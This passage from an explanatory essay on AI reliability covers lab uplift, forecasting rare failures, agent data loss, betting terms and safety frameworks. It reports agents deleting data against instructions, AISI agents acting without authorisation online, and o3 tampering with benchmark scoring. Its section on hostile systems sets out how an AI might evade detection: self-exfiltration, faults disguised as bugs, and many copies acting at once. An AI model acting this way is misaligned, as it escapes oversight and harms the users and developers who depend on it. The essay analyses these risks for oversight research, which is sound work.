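But the advice was often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis had implied that 56 of the 77 people with AI made a correct choice at the planning stage, but they found that only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, which suggests that practical skill was less of an obstacle than it had seemed.

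Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial could therefore find a larger benefit. Until someone runs one, there is only weak evidence that AI enables novices to succeed in the laboratory, and the contrary evidence comes from models more than a year old.

A trial with novices may also miss the people who matter most. People with some laboratory training need less help, ask better questions and are more likely to notice bad advice. If a few capable people are the main danger, the average result for undergraduates measures that danger poorly.

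### Rare failures in systems that people use constantly

A system that does legitimate work almost perfectly can still do a great deal of harm if people use it often enough. If it makes a serious error once in 100,000 uses, and people use it a billion times a day, it will make 10,000 serious errors every day.

Whether 10,000 errors a day is too many depends on what the errors are and what would happen without the system. Ten thousand pieces of bad medical advice would be a serious problem, but if doctors or websites gave the same bad advice ten times as often, the system would still be an improvement. The comparison changes if one error can affect everyone at once, for example by shutting down an electricity grid.

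Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such errors before release. If an error occurs once in 100,000 uses, a developer who tries 10,000 typical questions has about a 90% chance of missing it. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is probably no higher than one in 100,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to predict rare failures from a much smaller sample. Their method has four steps:

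1. Collect a sample of the questions that users might ask.
2. For each question, estimate the probability that the model will respond in a particular harmful way. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible outputs, so researchers can often estimate this even if the harmful response never appears.
3. Look at how the highest probability in the sample grows as the sample gets larger.
4. Extend that pattern to the number of questions the model will receive after release.

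The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into −log(−log p) and find that the highest transformed value in a sample rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one in a billion chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. The number of zeros in the odds has fallen by a third, from nine to six. If it keeps falling by a third each time the sample grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a one in 10,000 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a one in 460 chance. A model could therefore look safe in a small test and still produce harmful answers regularly once millions of people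 use it.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of harmful behaviour for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The method works only if future questions resemble the sample, and they may not if users learn new tricks or developers give the model new tools. Researchers also can't use it to predict a failure that nobody has thought to look for.

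### When agents destroy data

Agents can do more damage than chatbots because they act on their own answers. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database even though its user had told it not to make changes. That month, Google's Gemini command-line agent also destroyed a user's files. It tried to create a folder, did not detect that the command had failed, and moved the files as if the folder existed.

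Rabanser and colleagues cite the Replit case and one in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without asking the user to confirm it. They point out that developers had judged such agents capable in their own tests. In an average success rate, a deleted database and a badly formatted answer each count as one failure, even though a customer would accept many badly formatted answers to avoid one deleted database.

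We can't tell from either data loss how often agents fail in this way, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. But a single case shows that the failure is possible, just as a single success shows that a task is possible. For a company with one irreplaceable database, the possibility of such a failure may be enough reason to act.

The company can reduce the harm without a better model by keeping backups the agent can't reach, having the agent work on a copy, or requiring a person to approve every deletion. If an agent wrongly deletes data once in 10,000 tasks and each mistake costs $1 million, the average cost is $100 per task. If a backup reduces the damage to $1,000, the average falls to 10 cents, even though the agent makes the mistake just as often.

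These protections can fail too, often for the same reason as the agent. A backup is no help if the agent has permission to delete it. A person who has approved 500 harmless requests may not read the next one carefully. When a company calculates its risk, it shouldn't multiply the probabilities of these failures unless the failures are independent.

### How dependable a hostile system would have to be

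Some researchers worry that an AI system could come to pursue aims of its own and act against its developers. One argument for worrying less is that today's agents are too unreliable to get away with it, because a single noticeable mistake could expose a long secret plan.

Repeated attempts, which help a patient attacker, would work against such a system. If each hostile act has a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of getting through 300 acts unnoticed is only 5%. To have an even chance of getting through 1,000, the system would have to keep the risk below about 0.07% per act. Agents that finish 16-hour tasks half the time are far less dependable than that at most kinds of work.

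A test that went wrong at AISI gives this argument some support. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that the institute ran 122 times in the summer of 2026 with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. In one case, a person rejected something an agent was trying to get approved. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

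That incident shows that agents can act against people's wishes without being told to, and that clumsy attempts can give developers a warning. It is not evidence of a secret long-term plan, because the agents were trying to solve the challenge AISI had given them, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards.

One reply to the argument that a hostile system would need to be dependable is that it may not need a long plan. If a single act, such as copying itself to a computer its developers don't control, were enough to put the system beyond their reach, it would need to succeed only once, and its dependability over months would matter much less.

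A system's ordinary failures could also hide its hostile ones. If an agent often writes faulty code by accident, a fault it introduced on purpose may look like one more bug. Such a system needs to avoid suspicion dependably, which is different from doing its task dependably. As agents make fewer accidental mistakes, deliberate ones should become easier to spot.

Another reply is that developers run many copies of the same model. Suppose each hostile act has a 1% chance of succeeding, and each failure has a 5% chance of leading the developers to shut down every copy. If the acts happen one after another, the chance of success before a shutdown is 17%, the same as for the human attacker. Adding copies doesn't change that chance and only brings the outcome sooner. But if 300 copies act before anyone can respond, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%.

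This assumes that developers who catch one copy can stop them all. They often could, because the copies share the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and usually run on computers the developers control. Police have no such advantage over human criminals, since arresting one burglar does not stop the others. Developers lose theirs if some copies are running elsewhere.

The argument also depends on people correcting the problem when they get a warning. Suppose the developers in this example act on only one warning in five, because the others look like bugs or because fixing them would delay a product. Each failure then has a 1% chance of leading to a shutdown instead of 5%, and the system's chance of success rises from 17% to 50%. Developers can respond firmly, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after its agents compromised company systems in July 2026. But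 a developer that sees many small incidents and nothing worse may start to treat them as normal.

Finally, a system that succeeded only 1% of the time on average, but could recognise the rare occasions when its chance was 90%, could wait for one of those and give no warning beforehand. In the Princeton tests on GAIA, agents had not become better at judging their own answers, but improvement in that ability would weaken the argument that an undependable system is bound to give itself away.

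## Writing the standard into bets, forecasts and safety thresholds

People who bet on AI, forecast its progress or set limits on dangerous models have to decide in advance what will count as a success. If their wording doesn't specify the number of attempts, who judges the result or how much human help is allowed, they tend to argue about these terms afterwards.

### Ten images for each of five prompts

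In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader called Vitor $100 that within three years AI would master compositionality in images, which means putting the parts of a description together correctly. OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but might put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user asked for it on the fox. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix most such problems. Vitor thought fixing them would require a real internal model of the world and would be about as hard as building human-level AI.

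Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms in full. On 1 June 2025, one of the two would give the best image generator available five prompts, which asked for:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
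- a 3D render of an astronaut in space who is holding a fox in lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

The generator would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one image was "correct in every particular". Alexander could choose the generator, and the writer Gwern would settle any disagreement between the two bettors.

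These terms set a best-case standard. A generator that draws a scene correctly once in 15 images has about an even chance of getting at least one right in ten tries. With the same success rate on all five scenes, it would have about an even chance of winning the bet for Alexander, even though it would get 14 out of every 15 images wrong.

### An early claim of victory

Alexander announced a win after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced the humans with robots. Another Google model, Parti, got two scenes right within ten images each and a third on the eleventh image. By his marking, Parti would also have won if the terms had allowed one more image per prompt.

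Readers protested that the pictures were not quite right. Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The raters split evenly on the best llama, partly because some thought the bell looked like a globe. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly met the terms, and Alexander withdrew the claim.

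When Surge AI repeated the test in January 2024, it published the number of correct images for each scene. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten images, the farmer in two and the other scenes in none. Under the terms of the bet, it passed two scenes. It would have passed one if the terms had required at least half of the images to be right, and none if they had required all ten.

The new result also settled a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), which depended on whether Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, would be satisfied. Forecasters had put the chance of a yes at 90%, but the answer was no. They had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the image generators would become.

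Here is how the best generators did over the three years:

| Images from | Generator | Scenes passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

Judges disagreed about Imagen 3 as well. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited it with four of the five scenes, based on only four images per prompt.

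### The settlement and what it settled

On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Vitor conceded but complained about Alexander's conduct. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander admitted that he had changed the terms slightly, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. He apologised for this.

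The terms specified the number of attempts but not how clearly a bell had to be attached to a tail, so people argued only about how to judge the pictures. The argument ended when GPT-4o produced pictures good enough to satisfy even a strict judge.

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them. He asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeds on new prompts about as hard as the original five. He had already conceded that it fails on much harder ones.

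Marcus's test was also stricter than the bet. A generator that drew the five characters correctly 15% of the time would fail all four of Marcus's attempts about half the time, but it would have an 80% chance of at least one success in the bet's ten. To settle the broader question, the two would have needed to agree on how hard the prompts should be, have someone write new prompts after the developer had finished the model, and make the same number of images for each.

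### What "reliably" leaves out

Many people who want a stricter standard write "reliably" into their terms. This makes clear that one success is not enough, but not how many are. In its technical report on o3, OpenAI describes METR as estimating which tasks agents can "reliably" complete, then gives a time horizon for a 50% success rate, which few employers would call reliable.

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on in December 2024, with Brundage taking the optimistic side. One of its tasks is to "Reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines". The bet does not specify how many programs the AI has to write, what share must be free of bugs, or how long anyone should look for them. For 90% of 10,000-line programs to contain no bugs, the AI could make no more than about one mistake in every 95,000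 lines on average, which is a much stricter standard than most professional programmers meet.

A panel of judges will have broad discretion over such questions. But the terms also suggest allowing about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. With that much money, someone could generate hundreds of programs, test them all and keep the best. The judges will have to decide whether "reliably" applies to each program or to the whole search. A footnote to the bet requires 20 successes out of 20 for a different task, turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Twenty straight successes would show, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 86%.

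Some forecasting questions combine both standards. About 1,900 people have made forecasts on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and in early December 2026 their combined estimate was April 2030. According to the full criteria, which are copied on the prediction market Manifold, the AI must "reliably pass" a two-hour Turing test, in which judges talk to a human and a machine and try to tell them apart. Yet the criteria also accept a single demonstration. If a developer arranged 20 such tests, an AI with a 10% chance of passing each one would have an 88% chance of passing at least once.

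The same question sets a stricter standard for programming. The AI's first answer must be right on at least 90% of a set of interview-style problems, and the criteria explicitly rule out picking the best of several answers. This is pass@1 averaged over many tasks, which is much clearer than "reliably". But the criteria don't make clear whether a system could write a hundred programs internally, test them, and submit the best one as its first answer.

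Terms can also fail because nobody is left to judge whether they were met. The Loebner Prize was a yearly Turing test competition, and another Metaculus question uses its silver-medal standard to define "weakly general" AI. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* notes that nobody runs the competition any more. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous".

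Stating a failure rate removes some of the ambiguity in a word like "reliably". *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* includes a robot that can "reliably" wash dishes and put them away, but for Tesla's self-driving software it requires fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 300,000 miles without a major mistake. The two sides would still need to agree on what counts as major.

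### The success rate in AI 2027

Some forecasters specify a success rate. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, includes a milestone called the "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) translated this into a time horizon. As a first step towards the milestone, they required an 80% success rate on software projects that take a person about a month, and called the 80% figure "highly uncertain".

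They thought a success rate somewhat below 50% would be enough if AI systems' abilities were as evenly spread as those of human staff. Today's systems are much more uneven, so a rate above 90% might be necessary. They chose 80% because they expected superhuman coders to be less uneven than today's systems, and this rate also let them use METR's published figures.

The success rate mattered less than the length of the tasks. Lifland's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years on an extended version of METR's test, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half. They agreed on the milestone and the success rate, but their central estimates of the time horizon needed to reach it differed 80-fold.

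By August 2026, the group behind AI 2027 had moved away from this approach. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its forecasters are unsure which time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now put most weight on how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

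A company's preference between all of its engineers and all of its AI reflects the cost of checking and of errors, which a success rate leaves out. But outsiders can't observe this preference, because no company has to make that choice. A company might also prefer AI that fails often, if it is cheap and fast enough and the remaining staff can catch its mistakes, so the preference wouldn't show whether AI can work dependably.

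### When a company judges its own milestone

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in during over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, as mentioned earlier.

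OpenAI can fairly claim success by a best-case standard if its agents have completed some well-defined tasks that take a few days. The definition requires only that the system can do some tasks of this kind, and it allows human direction. The interventions do not contradict the claim unless people supplied so much of the solution that the success was theirs.

The agents clearly fall short of the standard of dependable, unassisted success. They would have completed fewer than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks without help even if every task had ended well, and many failed. OpenAI's separate report of 18 November put unassisted success on tasks of this length at 35% in October. These tasks are also much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition.

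A standard between these two may be the fairest, since human interns also need help. A research group could test whether an agent correctly finishes most tasks that take a few days, with about as much supervision as an intern gets. OpenAI's statement about interventions isn't enough to judge this, because it covers whether people stepped in but not how much help they gave. An agent that needs two ten-minute corrections on a six-hour task still saves the researcher more than five hours, but it may save very little if the researcher has to supply the central idea.

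Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Alexander also judged his own bet in 2022, and Surge AI's raters later reached a different result from the same pictures. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim as easily, because the tasks are private. But OpenAI did publish the interventions, which a company concerned only with looking good might have left out.

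OpenAI's next milestone is an "automated AI researcher", which it plans to build by March 2028. It could make this milestone easier to check by publishing a target success rate, a limit on human help and a sample of tasks beforehand, then letting an outside group grade the results.

### Do safety frameworks test for the best a model can do?

Companies also have to choose a standard when they decide which models are dangerous enough to need extra protection. The largest developers have written safety frameworks for this, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. Developers revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version:

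| Document | How hard evaluators should try | When to take precautions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Use the strongest settings and best available tools, on a version of the model that rarely refuses | When an internal safety group judges from all the evidence that the model has reached a threshold |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Match what realistic attackers could do, without the training that makes the model refuse | When the company can't show that the model is below a threshold |
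| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Give the model suitable tools and supporting software | When the model reaches an "alert threshold", which comes before the dangerous level |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Match the efforts of realistic attackers and minimise the risk of missing an ability | Before the model reaches an unacceptable level of risk, with a safety margin for gaps in testing |

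All four are closer to the best-case standard than to the dependable one, since they concern what a model can do when people try hard to draw out its abilities. This fits the argument that one success may be enough for an attacker. But Anthropic's policy and the EU code both refer to realistic attackers, so an ability that only a billion dollars of computing could reveal might not count.

Safety frameworks mostly describe the dangerous levels in words, without a success rate. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the highest cybersecurity level, Critical, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. "Many" implies more than one lucky break-in, but the framework doesn't specify how many systems or how many attempts the model may make on each.

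Evaluators can also score results in a way that suits customers better than people worried about danger. When METR tested o3 on making a program run faster, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing the timing functions. METR gives such attempts a zero, which is right for a customer because the program is no faster. But an agent that can secretly alter the measurements has shown an ability that matters for safety, so evaluators should record it separately.

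OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High level, the level below Critical, in all three categories of danger it tracks. METR did not think o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe either, but warned that tests of a finished model can give only limited assurance, because the model might hide its abilities or other people might find better ways to draw them out.

### Acting before the evidence is firm

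All four documents allow developers to act before they are certain. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against its use for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer rule out the need, as it had for earlier models.

OpenAI did something similar with a model it was still developing. On 7 August 2026, it began letting researchers run its Astra model only in more secure environments, because of "preliminary evidence" that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It did this before it had shown that Astra could dependably carry out attacks at that level.

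A critic could object that this approach exaggerates danger in two ways. Evaluators remove the model's refusals, give it the best tools and count its best results, so they measure capabilities that ordinary users will never have. The developer then treats an unconfirmed result as a reason to act. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra often failed to evade detection, which gives this objection some support.

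Precautions based on early evidence will also produce many false alarms. Suppose that one in 20 new models is dangerous, and that early tests flag every dangerous model but also 20% of the others. Out of 100 models, the tests will flag all 5 dangerous ones and 19 harmless ones, so only 21% of the alarms will be right. Staff who have seen several false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

The reply is that a precaution can be worthwhile even if it is usually unnecessary. If each alarm costs the developer $10 million, the 24 alarms cost $240 million. Catching the five dangerous models justifies that expense if each would otherwise do more than $48 million of damage on average, which is small for a serious attack on a country's infrastructure.

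Restrictions may also disrupt research less than they seem to. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, researchers' computing use for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but their use of other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures don't include the value of delayed results or the time researchers lost. Still, OpenAI could lift the restrictions if later tests were reassuring, whereas it could not recover a stolen model.

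Theft is also a good reason to test models without their refusals. Someone who has stolen a model can train it to stop refusing, so OpenAI learns little from its refusals about how securely to store it. Refusals matter much more when OpenAI decides whether to offer the model to the public through its own website, where it can also monitor users and close accounts. For that decision, evaluators need to test the model both with and without its safeguards.

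The objection is therefore right about how people should describe the results. A best-case test estimates what could happen if the safeguards failed, not how likely harm is. A developer can reasonably restrict a model based on such a test, but would mislead the public by citing it as evidence that an attack is likely.

### Rewriting "AI can do a software engineer's job"

Suppose two people disagree about whether AI can do a software engineer's job and want to bet on it. As it stands, the sentence could mean that an agent is able to do most of the tasks at all, or that an employer can hand over a task and expect to get it back done properly. The first is a claim about possibility and the second is about dependability, so the two people should write separate terms for each:

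| | Possibility | Dependability |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 unpublished tasks from the past year at ten software companies, each of which took an employee between one and ten days | The same 300 tasks |
| Attempts | 20 per task by the same agent | One per task by the same agent |
| Selection | One good attempt out of 20 is enough | None |
| Help | The agent can ask the questions an employee could ask, but nobody corrects it or suggests ideas | The same |
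| Cost | Up to $20,000 of computing per task, including failed attempts | Less than the employee's pay for the task, including other people's time spent answering questions |
| Checker | Hidden tests, then two engineers from the company who don't know who or what did the work, then a third who rechecks anything they accept | The same |
| Success rate | At least one success on 270 of the 300 tasks (90%) | Success on 280 of the 300 tasks (93%) |

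They would also need to agree on a deadline, someone to settle disagreements and what to do if a company withdraws its tasks.

The two claims require similar percentages but are very different. An agent with an independent 11% chance of success on every attempt would complete about 90% of the tasks at least once if given 20 attempts at each, so it could meet the possibility claim. With one attempt at each task, it would complete only about 33 of the 300.

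The threshold of 280 leaves some room for bad luck. An agent with a true success rate of 95% on such tasks would reach it about nine times in ten, while one with a true rate of 90% would reach it only about 3% of the time. But if the companies chose only tidy tasks with clear instructions, a good result would not show how the agent handles the rest of an engineer's work.

The third engineer matters most for the possibility claim, because each extra attempt is another chance for faulty work to be accepted. If the first two engineers accepted 1% of faulty programs, there would be an 18% chance that they accepted at least one of 20 faulty attempts at a task.

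The engineers should also review some of their colleagues' finished work without knowing whose it is. If they accept only 88% of it, the dependability claim requires more of AI than the companies get from their own staff. The two people could agree to use the human rate instead, as long as they wrote this into the terms before seeing any results.

Neither claim covers everything an engineer does. Engineers also help decide what the company should build, persuade other teams to cooperate and respond when a system fails at night. Anyone who thinks these are the essential parts of the job should add them to the tasks, along with a way to grade them.

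Some forecasters already give separate predictions for different success rates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicted a 90% time horizon of only hours or days. If both predictions are right, agents would probably meet the one-success standard on tasks of this kind but fail the dependable-success standard on the longer ones.
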